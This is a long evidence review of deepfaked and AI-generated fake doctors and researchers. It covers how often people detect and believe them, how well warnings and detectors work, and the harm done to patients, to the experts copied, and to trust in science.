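Retraction Watch's *‘Confusing and frankly, disturbing’* describes how someone posing as Ariel Karlinsky, a doctoral student in Jerusalem, submitted one of his real papers to a conference in Moldova. Checks on his qualifications or the text would have found nothing wrong. To detect the impersonation, the organisers would have had to contact Karlinsky at an address they had found independently.

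Lloyd argues that even small obstacles can help, because most fraudulent activity comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research and need cheap, automated ways to create identities. This is plausible for a company that creates accounts in bulk, but less so for an author who wants one paper accepted at a leading conference and would find it worth spending an hour to arrange a university alias.

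Shah and colleagues recommend linking reviewers to their earlier work, for example by requiring the same account or ORCID login that they used to publish it. An impostor who copied a researcher's list of publications still could not log in to that researcher's account. Researchers who have never published on the platform would need someone to vouch for them. Shah and colleagues also recommend looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline and making reviewer assignments harder to manipulate. Some conferences already assign reviewers partly at random, so even a successful impostor may not get the paper they want.

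Stricter checks can exclude honest people. Many researchers have no university email address, including some who are retired or work independently, and others prefer a personal one because they change employers. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* therefore recommends university logins and ORCID trust markers, with other ways to verify people who have neither. Passport checks are a last resort because they are intrusive and cost money. Northover's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* presents the framework as ideas that each publisher can accept or ignore. STM's Hylke Koers acknowledges in The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) that no framework can eliminate all fraud.

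None of this would have protected Spinellis or Topol, because the journals appear to have impersonated them and had no reason to check. The independent registry opensci.id is meant to help by linking verified researchers to their affiliations and publications. Dominy says publishers could flag a paper whose authors do not match the registry. Matching names would have exposed the Topol paper's sixth author, but Topol's own name would have matched, so the registry would also have had to ask him whether he wrote the paper.

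Spinellis proposes requiring authors to log in to ORCID and approve the link between their name and a paper's DOI. Papers that met this stricter standard could carry a visible mark. A predatory journal could still publish without the mark, so the proposal would work best if search services such as Google Scholar stopped adding unapproved papers to researchers' profiles.

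## Whether people recognise and believe the fakes

Recognising a fake, believing its claim and acting on it are separate outcomes, and most experiments measure only one or two of them. In a TikTok deepfake, for example, the surgeon Brad Weening appeared to say that turmeric reduces high blood sugar. A viewer could have recognised the video as fake and still believed the claim. Another could have thought the video was real but the claim was wrong, or believed the claim and never bought any turmeric.

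### Recognising a fake

*Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* (2023), by Doss, Mondschein and colleagues, mostly from the RAND Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University, tested deepfakes of people who speak publicly about climate change. About 3,000 people in the United States watched four clips of 10 to 15 seconds each. The speakers included the activist Greta Thunberg and Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist sceptical about climate change. They gave their own views in the genuine clips and appeared to argue the opposite in the deepfakes.

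Between 27% and 50% of answers, depending on the group, failed to correctly identify a clip as genuine or fake. This range includes answers about genuine clips and answers of "cannot tell", so it doesn't measure how many people the deepfakes fooled. On the deepfakes alone, adults were right 46% of the time and Carnegie Mellon students 80%. The students probably did better because many of them knew about AI.

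Results also varied between speakers. Adults were 39 percentage points less likely to judge the fake clip of Lindzen correctly than the real one. Only two of the speakers, Lindzen and the oceanographer Timothy Gallaudet, had scientific credentials, and every group except the Carnegie Mellon students judged the fakes of these two less accurately than the genuine clips. Scientists may be easier to fake convincingly because fewer people know their opinions, but two scientists are too few to test this.

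Other researchers have combined the results of many such tests. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 56 papers. A preprint of the analysis, *As good as chance*, puts overall accuracy at 55.5%, with a margin of error from 48.9% to 62.1%. Because that range includes 50%, people may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy for video alone was 57%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found 56.1% accuracy for still pictures of faces and concluded that people do better than chance. By either estimate, a viewer would be wrong more than four times in ten.

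Practice helps if people find out whether they were right. Feedback training, help from AI and similar methods raised accuracy to 65% in the preprint. Practice alone did not help in the climate study, where people's answers got worse as they saw more clips.

Much of this research used fakes that are now old. *Is this real?* (2026), for example, asked 1,901 students to rate clips from a dataset built for a detection contest that ended in 2020. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim used newer software and showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips without sound. Viewers judged 60% of all clips correctly, but they recognised only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description, which is worse than guessing. There were only six of these clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts.

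The same viewers recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, a technique some operators use to make a doctor appear to speak. But those clips came from a different program, so the result may reflect the program and not the technique.

In Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), *Sure Enough to Share?*, 973 American adults judged whether silent clips of everyday scenes were real or AI-generated. Half the clips were made with Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 or Midjourney. Participants got 62.5% right, close to the 62% or so they had predicted, but on average they ranked themselves 13 percentile points too high relative to other people. Those who were too sure of their individual answers were also more willing to share the clips. The accuracy figure partly depends on the choice of clips, which the researchers selected by difficulty after a trial run.

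Neither study included sound, which a fake video of a doctor talking needs. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real voice for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised AI-generated voices as such only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure is more relevant to a voicemail from the fake Marco Rubio, because the recipient is likely to wonder whether it sounds like Rubio, not whether software made it. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports that clones do not sound more human than real people, whereas some AI-generated faces look more human than real ones.

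Many viewers depend on visible flaws. In the climate study, adults and educators who considered the video's quality were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to identify a deepfake correctly. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) also found that distortions and deepfake artefacts can make a video less credible. Looking for flaws should help less as the software improves. None of these tests measured how many people recognise a current deepfake of a doctor speaking to the camera.

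### Believing the claim

The experiment closest to a fake-doctor advert, reported in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* (Lee and Hameleers, 2025), used the false claim that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. The researchers recruited 308 American Facebook users in May 2021. One group read a post that quoted a fictional "Dr Sarah Jones" of the World Health Organization. Another watched a 38-second interview with her, which the researchers made by putting a real doctor's face on a research assistant. A control group saw a post about a meteor shower.

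Participants then rated three false statements about cold drinks from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

| Group | People | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake interview | 103 | 3.10 |
| Text post | 105 | 2.63 |
| Control | 100 | 2.41 |

The deepfake group scored about 0.4 standard deviations above the control group and 0.27 above the text group, both fairly small effects. Its average score was still on the disagreeing side of the scale. The difference from the text group was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant without adjusting for people's prior beliefs about cancer. That adjustment is reasonable, but such a borderline result needs repeating with more people.

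The video had a stronger effect on people who said they cared about reaching accurate conclusions on health. Perhaps they treated seeing a doctor speak as evidence. The video did not change how willing people were to check the claim.

The text and the video attributed the claim to the same doctor, so the experiment tested the effect of video, not of a medical title. Dr Jones was also an invented expert, and nobody has yet run the comparison Malkoç proposed, which would add a deepfake of a clinician viewers recognise.

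Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, question whether deepfakes are more powerful than older kinds of false information. They found 22 relevant studies published by April 2024, but only six compared deepfakes with another format. Two of the six found that people rated deepfakes as more credible than text, two found that they did not, and two found that deepfakes were no more effective than text at creating false memories. Ching and colleagues conclude that fears about the technology go far beyond the evidence. A deepfake that persuades no better than an article could still be worth making if more people would watch it than read the article.

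An expert's standing may matter more than the format. *HSE scientists uncover how authoritativeness shapes trust*, a press release from Russia's Higher School of Economics, describes an experiment with AI-generated recordings of two celebrities, a doctor who supports COVID-19 vaccination and an actress who opposes it. In the recordings, each appeared to contradict their public position. Half of the 61 listeners supported vaccination and half opposed it.

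Listeners found the doctor more persuasive and trustworthy than the actress, whatever their own views, and were more willing to pass on the doctor's statements. Their brain activity showed a clear response to the mismatch when the doctor turned against vaccination, but little or none when the actress changed sides. Listeners seem to have noticed that the doctor's statement was out of character without trusting the doctor less than the actress. The release gives no effect sizes, and the experiment used only one doctor and one actress, who may have differed in fame, voice and likeability as well as expertise.

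Stronger evidence comes from a much larger study, although it concerns a crime. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two UK experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman accused a local politician of being the driver. In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced her either as a doctor and "respected local GP" or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions.

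People were more likely to think the politician guilty when the accuser in the fake video was a GP rather than a convicted fraudster, but no more likely to think the video was genuine. Comparing her with a fraudster probably exaggerates the benefit of being a doctor, and an ordinary neighbour would have been a fairer comparison. Authority may sometimes affect whether people recognise a fake too. Baydili and colleagues cite a 120-person experiment by Xie and Li in which AI-generated health news was harder to detect when it came from an authoritative source.

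People can also change their minds after watching a video they know is fake. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes deepfakes in which Donald Trump appears to retract false statements about wind energy. The deepfakes reduced belief in those statements, although nearly 80% of participants recognised the video as fake.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands, using fake videos of politicians expressing extreme views that were out of character. Viewers doubted the videos and did not adopt the views, but they thought less of the politicians. Fact-checks made the videos less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations, though most of the damage faded within a week. In the wind-energy study, by contrast,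 the audience accepted the message, a result that would be more useful to someone selling supplements.

Synthetic presenters may change health beliefs for longer. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) describes a month-long trial with 434 women who had low literacy. Some of them watched AI-generated presenters give accurate health information, and the study reports a lasting fall in their belief in misinformation. The control group watched nothing, so the presenter may have mattered less than the information. Still, a fraudster could use the same kind of presenter to spread false information.

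### What warnings change

If people can't reliably spot a deepfake, a platform could warn them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested such warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, which reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, the deepfake showed a fictional official admitting on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, it showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

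Some participants first saw a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. In the second experiment, others saw only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The table shows the share of people in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
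| Bribe, genuine recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, genuine recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

A specific warning nearly halved the influence of the bribery deepfake, but much of the effect remained. Warned viewers were still more likely to think the video showed the official was guilty than viewers who couldn't hear the confession over background noise. Only 10.4% of that second group thought so. In the first experiment, too, people who had seen the warning and the deepfake rated the official's guilt almost one standard deviation higher than people who had not heard the confession, which is a large difference.

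Among participants who agreed that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% still relied on it, depending on the experiment, so disbelief in the warning does not explain their reliance. These groups were small, with 30 to 52 people each.

The general warning made people less sure of the official's guilt, even when they had watched the genuine recording, but no more likely to think that the deepfake was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which may make people distrust all video. A false specific warning reduced reliance on the genuine bribery recording from 89.7% to 65.8%. Giving such a warning is one way to gain the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gets by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because people know that fakes exist.

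Participants read about a fictional official and may have treated the video as part of a story, just as a cinema audience calls a character a murderer while knowing that the actor has not killed anyone. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out.

Spearing and colleagues also found that a specific warning reduced the influence of the hit-and-run deepfake without removing it. The warning worked better when the woman was a respected GP than when the voice-over discredited her, the opposite of what they had expected. One likely reason is that people believed the GP more to begin with, so there was more for the warning to correct. Together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

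In their first experiment, the researchers gave the woman an Indian accent in one version, expecting prejudice to make her less credible. British participants believed that version more than the one with a British accent. The researchers suggest that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when they know the accent well.

### What this means for labels on fake doctors

An "AI-generated" label alone gives viewers less information than these warnings did. Participants in *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* knew an avatar was AI and still rated it as highly trustworthy, which was reasonable because its makers were using it openly to teach patients. Viewers of a deepfake need to know that the doctor never said the words, or that no such doctor exists.

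Labels on social media are also easier to miss than the warning Spearing and colleagues used, which appeared on its own for at least five seconds before the video. A small label beside a moving clip will probably have less effect, and platforms often fail to apply one.

The experiments on crime and politics may underestimate how well a warning can work against a medical deepfake. Spearing and colleagues think that people keep using a discredited accusation because they have no other account of who was driving. Someone who stops believing a fake endocrinologist can ask a pharmacist about metformin, so they have less reason to keep relying on what the fake said.

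But a confession loses most of its value once people know it is fake, while a medical claim may be true whoever makes it. A viewer can reasonably think "the doctor is fake, but turmeric might still work", because the label doesn't show whether turmeric works. Patients may also want the claim to be true, whereas nobody in the experiments had anything to gain from the official's guilt. A warning on a fake doctor will probably work only partly, but the exact percentages from a bribery story should not be applied to medicine.

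The best label would therefore also correct the medical claim. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment that used a misleading AI-written article. A general warning about AI errors did not work alone, but it eliminated the article's influence when combined with a later correction. In a study of 543 people by Xu and colleagues, which Baydili and colleagues describe, corrections from a government health authority worked better than those from a chatbot or an unnamed source.

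### From belief to a purchase

Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, none of which observed what people did in real life or followed up with participants later. Some asked participants whether they would share a video, or whether they remembered sharing a deepfake by mistake. Lee and Hameleers asked whether people would check the claim about cold water, but did not observe whether anyone did.

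People might become more likely to act on a fake's message as time passes. Psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which someone remembers a message but forgets the reason for doubting it. Ching and colleagues say that nobody had tested this with deepfakes. The study of politicians followed people for a week and found that the damage was fading, but opinions of a politician may not fade in the same way as a memory that a capsule helps the heart.

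Experiments of this size would probably be too small to measure purchases reliably. If one viewer in 2,000 buys a product, a group of 103 people, like the one that watched Dr Jones, would have about a 95% chance of containing no buyers. Yet that rate could be enough to make an advert with a fake doctor profitable, even if almost everyone who sees it ignores it. A small average change in belief therefore does not mean that the fraud is harmless.

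The patients who brought supplements to Da-Wen Lu's clinic in Taipei show that some people buy them, but not how many. Sellers and platforms could answer this better from their own records by comparing sales from adverts with and without a doctor.

### Detection software

Software could in principle check every upload before anyone has to judge it. In August 2026, journalists at Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those they found. Fooling a detector once does not show how often it fails on ordinary videos. But the makers of fake doctors can keep altering a clip until it passes, so a detector that a few journalists can fool is unlikely to stop them for long.

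A company's detector is also likely to work best on that company's products. If it finds nothing, the clip may be genuine or may have been made with another company's software. Fewer than half of the companies offer detectors, so a viewer who tried them all would still have no proof that a video was real.

Experts don't have much confidence in detection either. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *The Verification Crisis*, asked 21 AI researchers, policymakers and other specialists to rate five responses to AI disinformation from 1 to 7. Detection tools came last, with an average of about 3.4. The sample was small, mostly European and partly recruited through personal contacts, and the survey measured opinion, not how well the tools work. They also say that a new version of a generator can make a detector obsolete overnight.

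Detection tools may be particularly weak against videos of invented doctors. The *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* found that 98% of publications on detecting fully synthetic media dealt with images and only 2% with video. There is plenty of research on video, but almost all of it concerns manipulated real footage. That research should help more with fakes of real experts, such as the altered conference talk by David Taylor-Robinson, than with doctors generated entirely by AI.

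Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose it is right 95% of the time and checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are deepfakes. It would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 genuine videos, so most of its warnings would be false. Some of the false warnings would appear on real doctors' videos, and the bribery experiment suggests that many viewers would then trust them less.

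A platform could reduce that problem by using the software only to choose videos for a person to check. The reviewer would still need to find out whether the doctor exists and agreed to the video, because a hospital may have made an AI avatar of its own surgeon with the surgeon's consent.

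## Harm to patients, to the people copied and to trust in science

Evidence of harm outside the laboratory comes mainly from patients, doctors and hospitals describing what happened to them. In the table below, "documented" means that people have reported specific cases. "Plausible" means that the harm could easily follow from what people have reported, but the reports don't include the harm itself. "Untested" means that there isn't enough data to tell whether the harm occurs.

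| Harm | Grade | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients pay for useless products | Documented | Fraud totals cover every kind of scam |
| Patients stop or refuse treatment | Documented | Patients' own accounts, with little follow-up |
| Patients fall ill as a result | Plausible | Other causes are hard to rule out |
| Copied experts lose time and money | Documented | A small number of individual accounts |
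| Copied experts face lawsuits or discipline | Plausible | Doctors report the fear, not the event |
| Experts stop making public videos | Documented on a small scale | Mostly second-hand |
| Patients doubt a genuine doctor | Documented | Isolated cases |
| People dismiss an expert's real statement as AI | Plausible | More argument than cases |
| Trust in science falls overall | Untested | Surveys cannot separate fakes from other causes |

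### Money lost

Beth Holland, an American with lipedema (a painful build-up of fat in the legs), paid $300 for six bottles of a cream she saw advertised on Facebook. The advert included a deepfake of her own surgeon, David Amron. Amron himself says no cream can treat the condition. AI Incident Database's *Woman Speaks Out After Being Scammed by Ad With Deepfake* (2025), a copy of a report by the television programme TODAY, says the cream arrived but did not help. Holland got a refund after reporting the payment to her credit card company as fraud.

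Holland said she bought the cream because she thought it was connected with Amron. This fits Malkoç's prediction that a clinician the viewer recognises will be more persuasive than a stranger, although the advert also contained fake endorsements from Oprah Winfrey and other celebrities.

Other buyers have come to light by chance. Maurice Sholas, a New Orleans doctor who treats disabled children, says in AARP's podcast episode *Deepfake Doctors* that TikTok videos used his likeness to sell vitamins to Black Americans. After local television covered the story, a friend's husband admitted he had bought some because he thought the man in the video was Sholas. A patient of the cardiologist Eric Topol bought a fake memoir of him on Amazon that had an AI-generated portrait on the cover, according to The Seattle Times' *News Break* (2025).

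The president of New Zealand's national diabetes society knew of at least three doctors whom scammers had copied, and the society thought several patients had bought the supplements (RNZ's *Fears deepfake advertisements for medicines putting people at risk* (2025)). The product in the Jonathan Shaw video cost between A$300 and A$400.

These cases do not provide an estimate of total losses. *Deepfake technology exploited a well known endocrinologist's trust and authority* (Whitehead, 2025) reports that IDCARE, which helps victims of scams and identity theft, received more than 91,000 reports in 2024, with losses of over $580 million across every kind of scam. IDCARE's Kathy Sundstrom thinks scammers are moving from impersonating celebrities to impersonating respected people such as doctors. To count those cases separately, staff would have to record whom each scammer impersonated. The count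 would still miss people who received capsules, felt no better and did not realise that the doctor was fake.

### Treatment stopped or refused

The most direct evidence that patients have stopped treatment comes from the case of Rinki Murphy, a diabetes specialist in Auckland whom scammers copied in many videos. Health NZ, New Zealand's public health service, said people had told her they had stopped taking their diabetes medication and sent money for alternative products because they thought she had recommended them. In its statement, Health NZ did not say how many people did this or whether anyone's health suffered.

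Deepfake videos often tell patients to stop treatment. Pulse, a British site for health professionals, describes deepfakes that promise a permanent cure for diabetes or high blood pressure and tell patients they can stop taking their prescribed medicines. In a Facebook deepfake, another New Zealand diabetes specialist, Sir Jim Mann, appeared to urge patients to replace metformin with gummies (RNZ's *Diabetes doctor caught in deepfake deception* (2025)). Mann told the University of Otago that he had lost count of the people who had asked him about the product, and that some wanted to know where to buy it.

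Invented doctors seem to have the same effect. For *This is Medical Advice*, Sumter monitored 150 YouTube channels aimed at older people and went through 15,000 comments. On the channel of "Dr Claire Whitmore", an invented heart surgeon with more than 140,000 subscribers, a 72-year-old man with diabetes described following her advice. Over several months he added supplements and breathing exercises, halved his blood pressure medication and stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol. His real doctor was unhappy to learn of these changes.

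The channel's most popular video argues that high blood pressure is good for older people. It cites four studies, three of which do not exist. The fourth is SPRINT, a trial of nearly 10,000 people. It found that aiming for 120 instead of 140 in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) cut deaths among people over 75 by about a third. Sumter notes that doctors do debate how hard to treat frail patients, but the trial contradicts the video's main claim.

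Nobody has checked these comments against medical records, and a channel's owner could have written some of them. Some commenters may already have wanted to avoid medicine before they found the videos. One wrote that a doctor had recommended a statin after a stroke and added "i refuse", but this does not show that the video caused the refusal. The 72-year-old's comments are more persuasive because they follow one person's changes over time and credit the channel's advice. Murphy's account is stronger still because her patients approached her directly and had no audience to impress.

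Doctors in Taiwan also worry that patients will delay treatment. Jin-Shing Chen, the Taipei surgeon, told Wei-Ting Chen that some patients with cancer or chronic illness lose valuable time because they hope a cheap product will spare them conventional treatment. Some of the pills are little more than starch and flavouring, but even these can do serious harm if patients take them in place of medicine that works.

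### Why illness is hard to trace

*Investigation Update* (2026), from the US public health agency CDC, reports that ten people in eight states caught salmonella in an outbreak linked to Rosabella moringa capsules. Their median age was 70, three went to hospital and none died. The bacteria resisted all the antibiotics doctors commonly recommend for the infection. Seven of the eight patients interviewed had taken the capsules, and unopened capsules from one patient's home contained the same strain. The agency thinks the true number of cases was much higher, because many people recover without being tested.

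Rosabella, the brand that YouTubers promoted with AI-generated influencers, used many such avatars on TikTok to sell its moringa, according to The Star. A competitor, Humann, alleges in a lawsuit that Rosabella's owner, Ambrosia Brands, influenced the creation of hundreds of TikTok videos with AI-generated "doctors". The suit concerns beetroot products, not the recalled moringa. Ambrosia replied that Humann has not shown that the company induced other people's actions, 404 Media reports.

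To find the contaminated food, officials asked the patients what they had eaten in the week before they fell ill. The published results do not include anyone's reasons for buying the capsules. The capsules made people ill, and synthetic people advertised them, but honestly advertised supplements can also be contaminated. It is only plausible that a fake expert led one of the ten patients to take the capsules.

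Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old retired truck driver with an autoimmune disease, bought Rosabella moringa after seeing Facebook adverts. Kaur's *Your Wife Won't Recognise You* reproduces Wundrow's interview with The New York Times. She had no symptoms of salmonella, but her existing health problems got worse while she was taking the capsules. She could not tell whether the capsules were the cause and said, "I don't know how they could prove it either."

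The effects of stopping a medicine are even harder to trace. In an invented example, 10,000 people stop taking statins because of a video, and 250 of them have a heart attack in the following year instead of 200. None of the 250 can know whether they are among the extra 50. Their heart attacks would look ordinary and would be spread across hospitals in many towns. Clinics could learn more by asking patients who have stopped a medicine whether something online persuaded them, and recording the answer.

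### What happens to the people copied

Jonathan Shaw was on holiday when patients began to ring the Baker Institute, where he works, about a treatment he had supposedly recommended. He tried to remember which interview they could mean until his son sent him the link. The institute received dozens of calls, and Shaw told Whitehead that the staff time alone cost more than A$10,000.

Sholas asked public relations firms what it would cost to find the fakes and counter them with genuine material. They quoted $9,000 to $20,000, which he could not afford. When he complained to the person who had posted the first video, they left it online but gave his likeness wrinkles and worse teeth, apparently so they could deny it was him. They later blocked him, so he had to ask others to check whether the videos were still there.

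Some viewers treat the person shown as their own doctor. A woman named Goldman, whose AI double claimed medical credentials she does not have, told CBS News that strangers send her their medical histories and ask whether the product is safe for them. She has to answer these questions, from people who may be ill, though she has nothing to do with the product.

People who are copied often fear legal trouble. The fake Shaw said that Australia's medicines regulator had approved the product, which was false. Doctors can face significant penalties for making that claim. Shaw worried that someone would complain to the authorities and that he would have to prove the video was fake. The institute wrote to two regulators in advance to explain. Sholas is paid to give expert opinions in court cases, where lawyers question him about his reputation.

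According to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says a patient who is harmed could sue the doctor in the video. The association wants guidance on whether malpractice and cyber insurance would help. A doctor who had nothing to do with the video should have a strong defence, but would still have to pay a lawyer to present it. Neither Shaw nor Sholas describes an actual lawsuit or disciplinary case.

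The fakes can also damage a doctor's standing with colleagues. One advert presented Divya Perumal, the New Zealand eye specialist, as the inventor of a treatment that restores sight, and made her appear to attack other ophthalmologists for not using it. mivision's *Deepfake scam hits NZ ophthalmologist* (2026) reports that she first felt disbelief, then frustration, fear and concern for public safety. She thinks the scammers took the footage from her clinic's YouTube channel, which has teaching material for optometrists and colleagues (NBR's *Deepfake eye scam a public safety risk*). Even a doctor who never seeks a public audience can therefore have enough video online to be copied.

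Impersonation may discourage experts from making videos. Christopher Gardner, a nutrition scientist at Stanford, found at least six YouTube channels that used his identity. They had hundreds of videos, many with a cloned version of his voice, and most gave older people advice he does not endorse. EMARKETER's *AI doctor deepfakes are surging on social media* reports that he now wonders whether his own educational videos have mainly given scammers an opportunity. Shaw has heard from some colleagues that they refuse to make videos because people could use them to train AI.

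EMARKETER also cites a survey in which about 45% of doctors who do not post on social media said the risks outweighed the rewards. That figure covers every kind of risk and excludes doctors who do post, so it does not measure how many have stopped posting because of deepfakes.

Withdrawing does less to protect experts who already appear in many videos. Shaw intends to continue because so much footage of him is already public, and Sholas has responded by posting more. A young doctor with no videos online has more to protect by staying silent. If many young doctors did so, the public would hear from fewer new experts, and scammers would still impersonate the established ones.

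### Believing a false expert and doubting a real one

A viewer can trust a fake or reject something genuine. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calls the corresponding social dangers credulity and cynicism.

Even people who know an expert can mistake a fake for the real person. Sanjay Gupta, a doctor and CNN journalist, says that fakes of him, including one for an Alzheimer's "cure", have deceived some of his acquaintances. The mother of Gemma Newman, a British family doctor, thought a fake TikTok video of her daughter promoting beetroot capsules was real.

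Eleonora Teplinsky, an American oncologist whom impostors have copied, says the fakes undermine the usual advice to check that a doctor is real and has a hospital page. A search can also mislead people about an invented doctor. Sumter saw viewers defend the Claire Whitmore channel because a real doctor with a similar name works at a medical school. ChatGPT often suggests the name Claire Whitmore for such a character, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

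One of Shaw's long-standing patients saw a fake version of him criticise metformin on Facebook, believed it was real, and came to doubt Shaw himself. Partway through a consultation, the patient brought up the criticism and asked why Shaw still prescribed the drug.

Cynicism, by contrast, can grow as people learn about deepfakes. Shaw thinks people who discover the deception become less trusting of medical information in general. A campaign that tells the public to distrust online doctors could therefore prevent some purchases but also make genuine health advice less effective. The general warning in the bribery experiment similarly weakened the effect of a genuine recording.

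The liar's dividend depends on this doubt. A company could dismiss a scientist's recorded warning about its product as AI-generated, or a doctor who did endorse a useless supplement could blame a deepfake. Shaw's fear about regulators is the reverse of the second case. If an honest doctor cannot easily prove that a video is fake, a regulator will also struggle to disprove a dishonest doctor's claim that a real video is fake.

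Ferrara argues that this uncertainty rewards denial and delay, and makes it harder for everyone to establish who said what. The argument is theoretical, and Ferrara does not measure how often people benefit from denial or delay.

The dividend is probably smaller for a scientist's public statements than for a secret recording of a politician. A scientist whose warning has been called fake can repeat it at a press conference and point to the published research, whereas a politician caught on tape will not repeat the words. But repeating a warning takes time, and a day of doubt could matter during an outbreak or a drug recall.

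### Trust in science as a whole

Scammers have used the likeness of Wei-Ming Chen, who runs Taipei Veterans General Hospital, to sell creams and supplements. Chen considers the loss of trust in doctors the greatest harm, and worries that viewers will conclude that the profession has become unreliable. His hospital has trained its telephone staff to tell callers that its doctors do not sell medicine online.

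Sobkowicz (2026) reports in *Below the Surface* that in national surveys, people in wealthy democracies express quite high trust in research as a whole, but pockets of distrust show up when people refuse to follow scientific advice. Sobkowicz concludes that the data are too fragmentary to tell whether science is robust or close to a sudden loss of support.

Even a clear fall in trust in such a survey would not show whether fake experts had caused it, because opinions also respond to politics, epidemics and people's own medical care. In Kenya, medical negligence and high costs had already made many people distrust doctors, and fake doctors now exploit this by offering cheap remedies that the medical establishment supposedly hides (allAfrica's *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2026)). Distrust helped these fakes to succeed, so if a survey found more distrust among their viewers, it could be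 a cause of the viewing rather than a result.

Pollsters cannot solve this by asking people how many fake doctors they have seen, because deceived viewers do not know. The usual question about trust in doctors is also ambiguous, because a deepfake can shift trust from real doctors to a fake one without reducing the total. An admirer of Claire Whitmore might say that she trusts doctors a great deal while ignoring her own. Nearly 17 minutes of the 44-minute video on blood pressure are stories about patients, and most of these contrast people who obeyed their doctors and suffered with people who followed Whitmore and thrived.

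The overall effect on trust in science may well be small. Fake doctors make money only because people still trust doctors, and a viewer who discovers a fraud may blame the seller or the platform. Ching and colleagues found that fears about deepfakes went beyond the evidence, and in the experiment with politicians most of the damage to reputations faded within a week. Repeated exposure could still reduce trust slowly, and the effect could be larger among older people and patients with chronic illness, whom sellers target. For now, there is much less evidence that fake experts are reducing trust in science as a whole than that they are hurting particular patients and doctors.

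Researchers could measure the effect of fake doctors ethically by hiding fakes instead of showing them. They could recruit volunteers who already watch a lot of health videos and install a filter on their devices. For several months, the filter would hide videos of known fake doctors from a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and an equal number of unrelated AI videos from the rest. The researchers would then compare the groups' trust in their own doctors, in doctors generally and in scientists, and use pharmacy records to see who had stopped a medicine. They should also test whether volunteers believe genuine videos of doctors, because someone who had come to distrust all such videos would do well on a test that included only fakes.

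Such a study would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If only one volunteer in ten would otherwise have seen the fakes, the average difference would be a tenth as large and the study would need a hundred times as many people, so it should recruit heavy viewers.

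## What verification badges show

A verification badge is a mark beside an account indicating that the platform has checked something about the holder. Its value to a patient depends on what the platform checked. A blue tick beside a doctor's name can mean that the doctor is famous, has shown the platform a passport or pays a monthly subscription. The ticks look much the same in each case, and none of these requires a medical licence.

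| Badge or label | What the platform checks | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notability badge, common until 2022 | The holder is well known and, usually, has an identity document | The applicant invents the fame |
| X's blue tick | A subscription, a phone number and no obvious signs of deception | An impostor pays |
| Meta's subscription badge | Identity | The holder renames the account afterwards |
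| Facebook Verified | A video selfie resembles the profile photos | A real person falsely claims to be a doctor |
| LinkedIn's workplace check | A company email address or login | A hospital's accountant poses as one of its surgeons |
| YouTube's health label | A professional licence | An impostor applies with a real doctor's details |

Until late 2022, platforms usually gave badges to accounts for being notable. *I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta* (Powers, Gravel and colleagues, 2024) tracked the rules of eight platforms and found that all of them initially reserved badges for well-known people and organisations. But people can fake being well known. Fortune (2022) describes a ProPublica investigation into a scheme that allegedly used paid articles and invented music careers to get hundreds of people verified on Instagram. The man accused of running it denied any involvement.

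Meta now sells its badge as part of a subscription. In 2024, Meta required a government identity document that matched the name and photo on the profile. Its current help page still requires subscribers to pass an identity check to get the badge, but another Meta page describes the badge more loosely, as based on a user's activity "or information or documents you provided". Viewers can't tell from the badge whether Meta checked an identity document or relied on the user's activity.

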